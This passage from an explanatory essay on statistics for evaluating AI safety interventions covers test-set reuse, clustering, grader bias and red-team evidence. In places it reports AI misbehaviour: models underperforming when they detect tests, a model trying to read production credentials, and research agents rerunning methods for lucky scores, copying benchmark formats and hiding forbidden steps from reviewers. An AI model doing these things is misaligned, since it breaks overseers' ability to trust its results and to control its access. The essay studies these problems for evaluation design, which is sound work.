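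Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN with 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used two search methods, random search and the prompt-optimization software DSPy, each with four budgets. The table shows each reporting method's average distance from the reference value, in percentage points. The repeated-splits method picks the highest-scoring prompt on one half of the questions, scores it on the other half and averages the results over ten splits.

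| Search | Top score on all the questions | Top prompt, repeated splits | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

These figures may overstate SIREN's accuracy, because the reference value is the expected result of SIREN's own weighting rule. The experiments use scores between 0 and 1 and set τ to 1, so the weights barely favor the best prompt. If one prompt has 39% accuracy and another has 30%, the first gets only 52% of the weight. The reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, and a developer who deploys the best prompt should expect a better result. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the errors of the other methods partly reflect this difference.

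The repeated-splits column helps separate the two effects. Repeated splitting never scores a prompt on the questions used to select it, so its score differs from the reference mostly because it chooses the best prompt instead of averaging. The top score on all the questions is a further 0.7 to 0.9 points higher across the four rows. This gap is a better estimate of the winner's curse in these searches, though probably slightly too high, because choosing on all the questions also finds somewhat better prompts than choosing on half.

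The same issue affects whether tuning appears to help. For mathematics with random search, the top score matched the reference on whether the tuned prompts beat the default in only 21 of 44 comparisons, while SIREN matched it in 42. But these counts are for a nearly even mixture of the shortlisted prompts, so a tuned prompt could beat the default even if the shortlist's average doesn't.

A developer who adapts SIREN to safety interventions would need to choose weights that match what they will do. If they plan to deploy only the best candidate, a small τ matches that better than the value of 1 used in these experiments, although the confidence intervals become less reliable when candidates are nearly tied. SIREN's guarantee is also conditional on the finished search and its shortlist, so it doesn't cover how much the result would vary if the developer reran the whole search.

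## What if new candidates are designed from earlier scores?

A combination test lets the developer choose freely among A, B and C because all three were on the list before the first stage began. But early results often suggest a new candidate. The developer might notice a pattern in the prompts on which A failed and build D to address it. Closed testing requires the developer to name every hypothesis before seeing the scores used to test it, and the developer could not have named D before the first stage.

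Running D on the first-stage prompts doesn't give a valid p-value, because those prompts influenced D's design. If the developer designed D around failures on 500 particular prompts, D will tend to do well on those 500 even if it doesn't improve the model's behavior in general.

The bias can be large. Suppose a developer tries 20 small changes to a model's instructions, none of which has any real effect, and merges the ten or so that scored better than the baseline into one candidate. If the changes add up and their errors are independent and equally large, the merged candidate will have an average z of about 2.5 on the same prompts and will pass a cutoff of 1.96 about 79% of the time. Counting it as a 21st candidate and applying Bonferroni's correction raises the cutoff to 3.04, but the merged candidate still passes about 21% of the time. A valid correction would have to cover every combination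 the developer might have merged. There are more than a million, so the cutoff would be about 5.5.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, separate three sources of error in searches like this. Within-round selection favors whichever candidate was luckiest in that round. Repeated testing adds another chance of a lucky result in every round. Adaptive dependence arises when the developer uses earlier results to design new candidates, then evaluates them on the same data. Selection and repetition cause errors even when every round uses fresh data, but the developer can correct for them by counting tests. Counting the tests that took place doesn't remove adaptive dependence, which comes only from reusing data.

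### Adding a candidate midway

Clinical trials also add treatments partway through, as STAMPEDE did several times. Nobody in the trial receives a new treatment before it is added, so its patients are always new, which partly protects the trial from adaptive dependence. An AI developer lacks this protection because it can run the new candidate D on the old prompts in minutes.

Burnett, König and Jaki (2024), in *Adding experimental treatment arms to multi-arm multi-stage platform trials in progress*, show how to add an unplanned treatment and still control the familywise error rate. In their simplest case, a trial compares treatment 1 with a control and adds treatment 2 halfway through. Testing each at 0.05 would give a familywise error rate of 9%, so they use a closed test. Treatment 1 keeps its original test. They test treatment 2 at the full alpha, using only patients who enrolled after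 it was added. They also test the intersection hypothesis, that neither treatment works, on these later patients, at a level equal to the conditional error of treatment 1's original test. This is valid because the intersection hypothesis includes treatment 1's null hypothesis, and the original plan already limited the chance of wrongly rejecting that null.

The method lets researchers use any data from inside or outside the trial to decide when to add a treatment, which one to add, and how many patients it gets, as long as the trial is still running. But they can't evaluate the new treatment using data collected before it was added, including data from control patients. If the control group happened to do badly early on, that might be why they added the treatment, and reusing those results would make the treatment look better than it is.

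The main drawback is low power when the original treatment does badly. Burnett and colleagues simulated a trial in which treatment 1, if effective, had a 90% chance of passing its own test, and treatment 2 joined at the midpoint. The trial confirmed treatment 2 in 65% of runs when both treatments worked, but in 33% when only treatment 2 worked. The rate fell because poor early results for treatment 1 leave little conditional error for testing the intersection hypothesis.

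The same thing happens in the running example if D joins after the first stage. To claim D, the developer has to reject D alone and every set that combines D with one or more of A, B and C. C's first-stage z of 0.30 leaves a conditional error of 0.0067, so D needs a second-stage z of 2.47 to reject the set of C and D, compared with 1.96 on its own. If A also continues, adding D raises the z that A needs by as much as keeping B would have.

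Even after a developer drops a weak candidate, its results therefore make the replacement harder to confirm. Burnett and colleagues acknowledge that researchers in this position may prefer a separate study with the full alpha. Developers usually redesign because the early candidates scored poorly, so a plain test of D on fresh data will often be better, provided they commit to it before the first stage.

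Adding treatments to the existing trial takes fewer patients than running separate trials. In a larger simulation, two treatments joined two others after the first analysis, and one treatment in each pair worked. The combined trial confirmed the effective added treatment 64% of the time with 71 patients on average. Separate trials confirmed it 82% of the time but needed 86 patients, and they didn't control the error rate across all four treatments.

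Another approach is to test the redesigned version only if the version it came from passes. *Adding dose modifications into Phase II and Phase II/III seamless trials* (Spivack, Cheng and Levin, 2019) illustrates this with an invented continuation of a real trial of coenzyme Q10 for the nerve disease ALS, at an alpha of 0.10. The 2,700 mg dose beats 1,800 mg in the first stage, but its effect looks modest, so the investigators add a 3,000 mg dose. At the end, the 2,700 mg dose passes on data from both stages, so they can test the 3,000 mg dose at 0.037 on second-stage data alone. It passes with a z of 1.82. The investigators didn't have to specify the new dose until they first used it. But it could not have passed if the 2,700 mg dose had failed, which makes this approach less useful for replacing a candidate that doesn't work.

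Some trials keep adding treatments for years. In *A multi-arm multi-stage platform design that allows pre-planned addition of arms*, Greenstreet, Jaki and colleagues (2021) control the familywise error rate when the additions are part of the original plan. *Online error control for platform trials* (Robertson, 2022) considers hypotheses that were not fully specified at the start, and *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) covers trials where the number of treatments is not known in advance. Online methods allocate alpha to hypotheses as they arrive. This corrects for repeated testing, but a developer using such a method would still need new data for each redesigned candidate.

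### Reusing a hidden evaluation set

Sun and colleagues propose REUSE, a method that lets a search use the same evaluation set in every round. They developed it for AI agents that repeatedly improve their own prompts, code or training, where each accepted change becomes the starting point for the next.

Before the search begins, the developer draws a set of tasks and hides it from the proposer, the person or AI system that designs the candidates. In each round the proposer submits K candidates, and the evaluation software compares each one with the current system on the hidden tasks. If any pass, the one with the largest measured gain becomes the current system. The proposer learns only which candidate, if any, was promoted, and not the scores. It can use separate development data however it likes.

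This restriction makes it possible to list the hypotheses in advance. In principle, the developer could write down every sequence of promotion decisions that the proposer could receive. Each sequence determines what the proposer will submit next, because nothing else about the hidden tasks reaches it. (If the proposer uses randomness, its random numbers can be treated as drawn in advance.) A comparison along any one sequence is therefore an ordinary valid test. The real search follows only one sequence, but the developer has to correct for all of them.

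In round t, after p promotions, each comparison gets an error budget of

δ = α wₜ vₚ / [C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

where wₜ = 1/[t(t + 1)] and vₚ = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)]. C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds ended in a promotion. There are Kᵖ ways to choose the winners of those rounds, and the last factor of K covers the candidates in the current round. The weights w and v divide alpha among rounds and among promotion counts, and neither set adds up to more than 1. Summing over everything that could happen gives

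P(any false promotion) ≤ Σₜ Σₚ C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ × K × δ = α Σₜ wₜ Σₚ vₚ ≤ α

With an alpha of 0.05 and three candidates per round, each comparison in round 1 gets 0.05 × 1/2 × 1/2 / 3, or about 0.0042. By round 10, after two promotions, there are 36 × 9 = 324 possible histories with three comparisons each, or 972 comparisons in total. Each of these gets 0.05 × 1/110 × 1/12 / 972, or about 4 in 100 million.

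When tasks are scored pass or fail, REUSE uses only the tasks on which the candidate and the current system get different results. If the candidate is no better, it should win at most half of these on average, so its p-value is the probability that a fair coin tossed once per task gives at least as many heads as the candidate has wins. This test uses half of δ, and the other half is used for a lower bound on the size of the improvement.

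| Round | Promotions so far | Possible histories | Budget per comparison | Wins needed if the systems differ on 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.0042 | 65 |
| 5 | 1 | 12 | 0.0000077 | 73 |
| 10 | 2 | 324 | 0.000000039 | 78 |

The budget shrinks about 100,000-fold by round 10, but the number of tasks the developer needs grows far more slowly. The smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect is roughly

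√[2d ln(2/δ) / n]

where n is the number of hidden tasks and d is the share on which the two systems differ. With 2,000 tasks and a d of 7%, this is 2.1 percentage points in round 1 and 3.5 points in round 10.

The need for a rising standard extends beyond this formula. Sun and colleagues prove that for a broad class of threshold rules, a proposer that sees only promotion decisions can eventually force a false promotion if the thresholds rise too slowly. The proposer attaches useless features to small real improvements, learns from the promotions which of those features happen to raise scores on the hidden set, and then submits them together, much like the developer who merged ten lucky changes. The proof uses graded scores, so it doesn't directly cover pass-or-fail tests.

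### How REUSE performed

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on the task of predicting from map data whether a patch of forest has a particular type of tree cover. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to a machine learning pipeline in each of 200 rounds. The researchers ran every method 30 times with an evaluation set of 2,000 examples and 30 times with 10,000. They counted a promotion as false if it brought no improvement on a set of 50,000 examples that no method could use.

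| Promotion rule | False promotions (2,000 examples) | Final improvement, points | False promotions (10,000 examples) | Final improvement, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain on the evaluation set | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 71 of 426 | 7.19 |
| Largest gain, building on any of the top four systems | 89 of 429 | 6.72 | 59 of 410 | 6.85 |
| Each candidate tested at 0.05 | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 3 of 243 | 7.23 |
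| Bonferroni for all 1,600 comparisons | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 of 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 of 177 | 7.19 |

The share of promotions that were false fell from as much as 20.7% to 0%. Bonferroni's correction also produced no false promotions, even though it ignores adaptive dependence. However, it made little progress with 2,000 examples.

Much of REUSE's advantage over Bonferroni probably comes from its proposer, which screened candidates on 20,000 development examples and submitted only those that already looked clearly better. As a result, it used the hidden set only about four times per run in a follow-up with 2,000 examples. With one candidate per submission (K = 1), the fourth submission after two promotions gets a budget of about 7 in 100,000. A variant that used the hidden set in every round also made no false promotions, but it made only 30 promotions in total with 2,000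 examples and 100 with 10,000.

The hidden test did matter when screening was weak. With only 500 development examples and a lower bar for submission, REUSE rejected all nine submitted candidates that brought no improvement. The same search without the hidden test made six false promotions in ten runs.

False promotions did little harm to the final system here. Taking the largest gain improved it about as much as REUSE did, because most of the false steps were small. With 2,000 examples, that rule's evaluation scores overstated its final improvement by only 0.43 points. Sun and colleagues note that reusing benchmarks often causes less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts, and Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, investigate what keeps the gap small when AI agents do machine learning research. REUSE is therefore most useful to a developer who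 has to vouch for every step, and may add little for one who only wants a better final system.

Sun and colleagues' experiment used tabular classification, where every example had a known right answer, and they leave safety measures to future work. The guarantee also requires that the proposer has no other access to the hidden tasks. A developer can't assume this, given the gaming seen in automated safety research.

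### Earlier ways to reuse a test set

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduced the reusable holdout, which protects a test set by limiting what people learn from it. An analyst develops a model on training data and checks it against the holdout through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst learns only that the results on the two datasets agree if they are close, and otherwise gets the holdout result with random noise added. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for releasing statistics that reveal very little about any one record. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided the analyst overfits at most about n² times, where n is the number of records.

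Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler argument that is a precursor to REUSE. If everything an analyst has learned from the holdout fits into k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ things they could have learned, so multiplying the error probability by 2ᵏ accounts for all of them. REUSE counts more finely, by grouping histories according to their number of promotions. Nine rounds with three candidates each have 262,144 possible histories, but only 324 of them contain exactly two promotions.

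*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to medical software, where a developer may want to update an approved algorithm many times but has few labeled patients. The developer submits one change at a time and learns only whether it was acceptable. Because each change can depend on earlier results, T changes give 2ᵀ − 1 possible hypotheses, or 32,767 for 15 changes. Instead of dividing alpha equally among them, the paper uses a graphical procedure that passes a hypothesis's alpha on after each approval. The procedure is a closed test with a shortcut, which is essential because the changes the developer would have submitted after different results are never observed.

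One simulation modelled a developer who tried to exploit a test set of 100 observations over 50 changes, starting from the best possible model so that no change could help. Testing each change at 0.10 without correction led to approval of at least one inferior change in 75% of runs. The proposed methods kept this to 10%, as intended. In another simulation, with 800 observations and 15 mostly beneficial changes, splitting alpha equally led to two approvals on average, and passing alpha on raised this to 4.5. Also allowing for the similarity between successive versions raised it to 5, or to 5.5 if the developer wrote down a default updating plan in advance.

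REUSE doesn't pass alpha on after a promotion, so a version that did might detect smaller improvements. The procedures from Feng and colleagues test only one change at a time, while REUSE can compare several candidates in each round.

### Reuse or fresh data?

The simplest alternative is to buy a fresh set for every round. This removes adaptive dependence, so the developer only has to correct for selection and repeated testing. The table below compares the costs for ten rounds with three candidates each, at an alpha of 0.05. It assumes a worthwhile candidate improves on the current system by 3 points, the two systems differ on 7% of tasks, and the developer wants a 90% chance of detecting the improvement. For REUSE, the set is large enough for round 10 after two promotions.

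| Approach | Tasks to write | Answers to grade |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh set every round, Bonferroni for 30 comparisons | 13,700 | 54,600 |
| One hidden set with REUSE | 3,500 | 109,000 |
| One fresh test of the final system against the original | 660 | 1,300 |

REUSE needs about a quarter as many tasks as fresh sets but twice as many graded answers, because every candidate has to run on the larger set. This suits medical prediction, where the same labeled patient can be used to test any number of algorithms with almost no extra work. In the simulation by Feng and colleagues, splitting the 800 observations into 15 fresh sets would have left only 53 for each change. In safety evaluations, new prompts are often fairly easy to produce, but people may have to review each new answer. Fresh sets would then take less work, unless an automatic grader can do the marking.

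The test set size that the reusable holdout needs is harder to calculate in this way, because it depends on how much noise the developer adds. Feng and colleagues consider that methods based on differential privacy require test sets too large for many applications.

A single fresh test at the end needs by far the least data, although the table leaves out the development data that the search would use. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) follows this approach. It lets an automated search change hypotheses, code and data in response to validation scores, then evaluates the frozen selections once. The final test can't show which of the accepted changes helped, and a developer who deploys each new version as it appears can't wait for it. But it is enough to support a claim that the finished intervention makes the model safer than the original, and the proposer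 can see every development score along the way.

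## When is a second evaluation of a model independent of the first?

A test on fresh data and a combination test are both valid only if the second-stage result doesn't depend on what the developer saw in the first stage. Drug trials largely ensure this by enrolling new patients, but a model evaluation has no single equivalent of a patient. The developer can draw new tasks, wordings, responses, training runs or judges. A second stage may change only one of these and reuse the rest, so the conclusions it can support depend on which ones are new.

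| What the second stage samples again | What the result can support |
|---|---|
| Responses to the same prompts | A claim about this trained model on those prompts |
| Wordings of the same tasks | A claim about those tasks, however users phrase them |
| Tasks | A claim about this trained model on tasks of that kind |
| Training runs | A claim about the training method |
| Judges | A claim that doesn't rest on one judge's habits |

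### Many responses to few prompts

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 answers by sampling ten responses to each of 100 prompts. Responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so the tenth adds less information than the first. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the loss with the standard design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. The effective sample size is the number of responses divided by the design effect. The last column below shows how often a useless candidate would pass at 0.025 if the developer counted all 1,000 responses as independent and tested the baseline on separate prompts.

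| Within-prompt correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size | False-claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 526 | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 182 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 110 | 26% |

Sampling more responses to the same prompts doesn't solve the problem. If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, 100 prompts never give more information than 200 independent responses, even with 1,000 responses to each prompt.

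If both models answer the same prompts, the relevant correlation is between the differences in their results on the same prompt. If the candidate leaves every prompt's failure rate unchanged, these differences are uncorrelated, and each response can be treated as a separate observation. But the null hypothesis also includes candidates that fix some prompts and break others with no average benefit, and their differences are correlated within a prompt. The simplest safe analysis averages the responses to each prompt and treats the prompts as the observations.

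Published results sometimes mix the two counts. In a test of Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one response worse than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. Users receive single responses, but nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how often a single response is bad, because the company didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were.

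Prompts can be clustered too. If a developer writes 1,000 prompts from 40 templates and the correlation within a template is 0.1, the effective sample size is about 294. Results on new prompts from the same 40 templates would also share some chance error with the old results. The wording of a task can change results a great deal. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found that a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, complied with 13.1% of a set of harmful requests as originally written and 91.5% in the most effective of 20 styles.

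In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) checked how much repeated runs had influenced their results. They tested whether six models acting as agents would make forbidden tool calls, such as retrieving patient records, under three system prompts. They ran each configuration three times and treated the runs as independent. After a Bonferroni correction, 16 of 18 comparisons between system prompts were significant. They then kept one randomly chosen run per configuration, which cut each group from about 252 interactions to 84. Across 100 random draws, 13 of the 16 comparisons remained significant, and the other three had the smallest effects.

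This is good evidence for the large effects, but it doesn't show how much the clustering mattered. Discarding two-thirds of the data would eliminate some of the weaker results even if the runs were independent. Some clustering also remains, because the 84 interactions left are 42 scenarios in two wordings each.

### One trained model or the training method

Testing on new tasks can confirm that a particular checkpoint, the model saved from one training run, is safer than the baseline, but not that the training method would work again. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests, then sampled eight responses to each of 200 harmful prompts. The share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 7.6 points for the reduction. They calculated the interval by resampling whole prompts, which correctly accounts for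 the clustering of responses by prompt. They trained only one checkpoint with each method, and they acknowledge that the interval covers only those checkpoints. They also note that they had checked earlier exploratory runs on the same 200 prompts, and that the same Claude model did the grading in both training and testing.

Training luck is a particular problem after selection, because a checkpoint that is safer by chance keeps that advantage in the second stage. Suppose three training methods have no effect on average, but the true failure rates of individual checkpoints vary with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The developer trains one checkpoint with each method, picks the best on a first stage with a standard error of 1.9 points, and tests it on fresh prompts with the same standard error. The chosen checkpoint will pass about 18% of the time. In nearly all of these cases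 it is somewhat safer than the baseline, but the developer would be wrong to conclude that the method makes models safer on average.

A developer who will deploy that exact checkpoint may not mind. A developer who plans to use the method on the next model has to repeat the training several times and treat each run as one observation. The standard is high when there are few runs. If the results are roughly normal, the average improvement over a fixed baseline has to be 4.30 times its standard error with three runs and 2.26 times with ten. A filter or a standing instruction that involves no training avoids this source of variation.

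*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) offers a better design. Plaut trained four models to act more safely as agents, then trained them to be more helpful, to see how much of the safety gain would last. Each of three random seeds split the 144 tasks differently, with 72 for training and 72 for testing. Two language models served as graders, and each trained model was tested with the grader that had not been used in its training. About 84% of the safety gain lasted, with a 95% interval of 79% to 90% in one of the two main settings. The interval comes from resampling tasks, graders and seeds, but it may be too narrow because there were only two graders and three seeds. The experiments took roughly 400 GPU-days in total, which helps explain why many researchers train only once.

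### Corrections when there are few independent units

Counting the right units often leaves a developer with a small sample. Arawjo tested corrections for multiple comparisons on simulated evaluations with as few as 15 items. Each simulation ran 3 to 20 conditions, such as different models or prompts, on the same items and compared every pair at an alpha of 0.05. The table shows the familywise error rate for pass-or-fail scores.

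| Correction | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, Holm or Shaffer | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.0% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Westfall–Young | 1.8% | 3.9% | 6.9% | 4.9% |

Shaffer's procedure refines Holm's for comparing all pairs, and the last two methods use resampling to allow for correlation between the comparisons. The simple corrections are safe but very strict in small samples, partly because the underlying test is already strict. With 20 items, that test's error rate for a single comparison is only 0.9%.

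The choice of correction had little effect on power. Averaged over the pass-or-fail simulations, Bonferroni's correction distinguished the best condition from all the others 21% of the time, and the Shaffer and Romano–Wolf corrections did so 23% of the time. The number of items can matter much more. In an example with eight prompts for sorting support tickets, the recommended intervals ruled out the worst prompt in 3% of samples of 20 tickets and 97% of samples of 80. With 20 tickets, ordinary bootstrap intervals seemed to separate the prompts better, but even after a correction for multiple comparisons, at least one of the 28 intervals missed the true difference about 90% of the time.

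Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items, unless the rarer outcome occurs fewer than five times in any condition. That exception will be common in safety evaluations, where failures are often rare. The study's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so three or five training runs would be too few.

### Shared data and shared errors

If the two stages share data, the second p-value depends on the first, which violates the p-clud condition. For example, a developer might test A on new prompts but compare it with the baseline's old answers. If the groups are the same size, the two z-scores have a correlation of 0.5, like those of two candidates that share a baseline. An equally weighted combined score then has a variance of 1.5 instead of 1, so a single useless candidate passes 5.5% of the time instead of 2.5%. If the stages instead shared a fifth of their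 answers from both models, the candidate would pass 3.7% of the time.

A test that uses only the second-stage z-score is less vulnerable to a reused baseline, because an error in the baseline doesn't affect which candidate scores highest. But if a useless candidate scored above 1.96 in the first stage, perhaps because the baseline did badly by chance, it has about an 18% chance of passing again. Running the baseline on the new prompts removes this dependence between the two stages.

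New prompts can't remove an error that the grader makes in both stages. If the grader gives higher scores to responses that contain warnings, for example, both p-values can be valid for those scores without showing that the intervention improves safety. Bonferroni's correction, closed testing and combination tests don't correct this error because they only limit errors due to chance.

Arawjo shows how convincing such a result can look, using 860 student essays on four topics. Six language models graded the essays, and their average scores agreed well with those of trained raters on a random sample. An ordinary test on the models' scores found a difference in quality between the topics (p = 0.00019). The trained raters' scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). Using 30 human-graded essays per topic to correct for the models' bias raised the p-value to 0.31. Arawjo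 repeated the corrected analysis with 300 random samples of human grades, and 3.7% of them produced a reportable false finding. The correction requires a random sample of human grades that the developer has not used to tune the grader.

Two evaluations can also share an error because they use the same benchmark. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models (trained them further for a particular use) on five datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts from four sets. After fine-tuning on school math problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers much less often than the original model on SORRY-Bench (440 prompts) but more often on BeaverTails-Intent (500 prompts). With sets of this size, chance may explain some of the disagreement.

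The results also depended on the grader. As Llama-3.2-1B trained on general instructions, its answers became less harmful by one grader's scores, but by another's it complied with harmful requests more often. The two graders measure different things, since a model can answer a dangerous question without giving dangerous help.

In other cases the grader was wrong. Versions of Qwen-3-4B trained on multiple-choice science questions often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the Llama Guard grader marked many of those letters as unsafe. The measured harmfulness rate of the most accurate version was 48.7%, up from 27.0% before training. A second stage with new prompts and the same grader would probably seem to confirm that training had made the model less safe, even though much of the change was a loss of coherence.

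Using a different grader for the second stage, as Plaut did, protects against a model that has learned one grader's quirks. It offers less protection against errors that language models tend to share, such as a preference for longer answers.

### What a clean result can prove

Red-team evaluations try to provoke harmful behavior, and developers often cite a lack of failures as evidence of safety. Kaur asks how far such a result should change someone's mind. Let p₁ be the harm rate if the model is unsafe and p₀ the rate if it is acceptable. If n independent prompts produce no harm, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

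[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

The table gives the number of prompts needed when the acceptable rate is half the unsafe one.

| Unsafe harm rate | Odds fall to a half | Odds fall to a tenth | Odds fall to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Kaur concludes that a clean benchmark result is real evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones. Larger benchmarks become impractical for the rarest failures, so developers need another kind of evidence. The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. Someone who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe, and considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should want those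 odds to fall to 1 to 100 before deploying.

These figures describe changes in belief, so they don't limit the rate of false claims the way alpha does. They also concern one model at a time. Showing that a candidate is safer than the baseline is harder. At an alpha of 0.05, the eight suites would detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% only 15% to 59% of the time. Clustered prompts also raise the chance that an unsafe model will produce no failures.

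Kaur counts an expert's whole attack campaign as one trial, even if it includes 100 prompts, because each prompt is based on the last reply. A second independent trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, about as much as 4,400 benchmark prompts do when the unsafe harm rate is 1 in 1,000. A high attack success rate is not enough to make a campaign informative, because if this campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would divide the odds by only 1.5.

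Kaur's percentages are illustrative. Measuring real ones requires a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the flaw. Kaur says laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their attacks on these models succeed.

### Models that recognize tests

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Kaur cites earlier work showing that models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation. If the model under test does this and the positive control doesn't, a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

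Fresh prompts don't help if they are recognizable as tests in the same way as the first set. Suppose the baseline and a candidate both fail on 10% of ordinary requests but never fail when they recognize a test. If the baseline recognizes 20% of the test prompts and the candidate recognizes 50%, their measured failure rates will be 8% and 5%. A second stage with about 1,400 fresh prompts per model would then have a 90% chance of confirming an improvement that doesn't exist in ordinary use. The p-value would be valid, and adding prompts would make the false conclusion more likely. Training against one style of test could plausibly produce such a candidate.

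Kaur argues more generally that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it detects a test, every result reflects that strategy, and no number of tests can provide more information than the strategy reveals.

Test prompts may be easy to recognize. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This doesn't show that models notice the difference, and real attackers' prompts may look more like the tests than ordinary queries do.

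In a related experiment, Cartagena and Teixeira ran the same scenarios without monitoring, with silent monitoring, and with software that blocked forbidden tool calls. Silent monitoring changed the rate of attempted forbidden calls by at most 2.7 percentage points and blocking by at most 4.5, and neither change was significant for any model. However, the study could reliably detect only changes of at least 10 to 13 points. All three conditions also used simulated tools, so a model that recognized it was being tested could have behaved the same way in each.

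In one of their scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt but still tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the access controls would stop anything improper. Recognizing something suspicious doesn't always make a model more careful. If a model took more risks because it believed the tools were fake, a test would make it look less safe than it is.

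A developer could reduce the problem by drawing the second stage from real requests logged before anyone designed the candidates. But serious failures may be too rare among these requests to compare the models.

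## How would this apply to a real search for safety interventions?

Anthropic published a search of this kind in August 2026, with far more candidates than A, B and C. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in small open-weight language models. For each kind, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature and the other agents' results, write up a method, train the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and submit the trained model to a separate evaluator. The evaluator tested it on three to five public safety benchmarks, averaging about 200 test examples each, and posted the scores on a shared leaderboard. The agents knew which benchmarks the evaluator used but never saw the test examples.

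The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap to 1.0. The leaderboard used the geometric mean of this fraction across benchmarks, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them.

| Failure | Methods proposed | Gap closed by the best method | Size of the larger model tested later |
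|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | 2× |

These percentages are first-stage results. Each is the best of many noisy scores, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases them upward. The agents also used each score to design the next method, so correcting for the number of methods would not be enough. For each failure, the researchers had picked the target model with the most room to improve, which favors models whose baseline scores were low by chance. Still, luck on a few hundred examples can't close 82% of the gap, and Anthropic reports that repeated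 searches on deception closed 85% on average.

AI monitors read the transcripts of all 1,601 attempts, and the researchers excluded 39 of them (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one of these. One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the 39 became a reported method. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors caught.

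### What each set of scores can support

For each failure, the researchers ran the top three methods from the leaderboard on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and kept the one that did best. They then tested that method with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios meant to provoke the misbehavior and converses with the target. A judge rates the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 to 10, where higher is worse.

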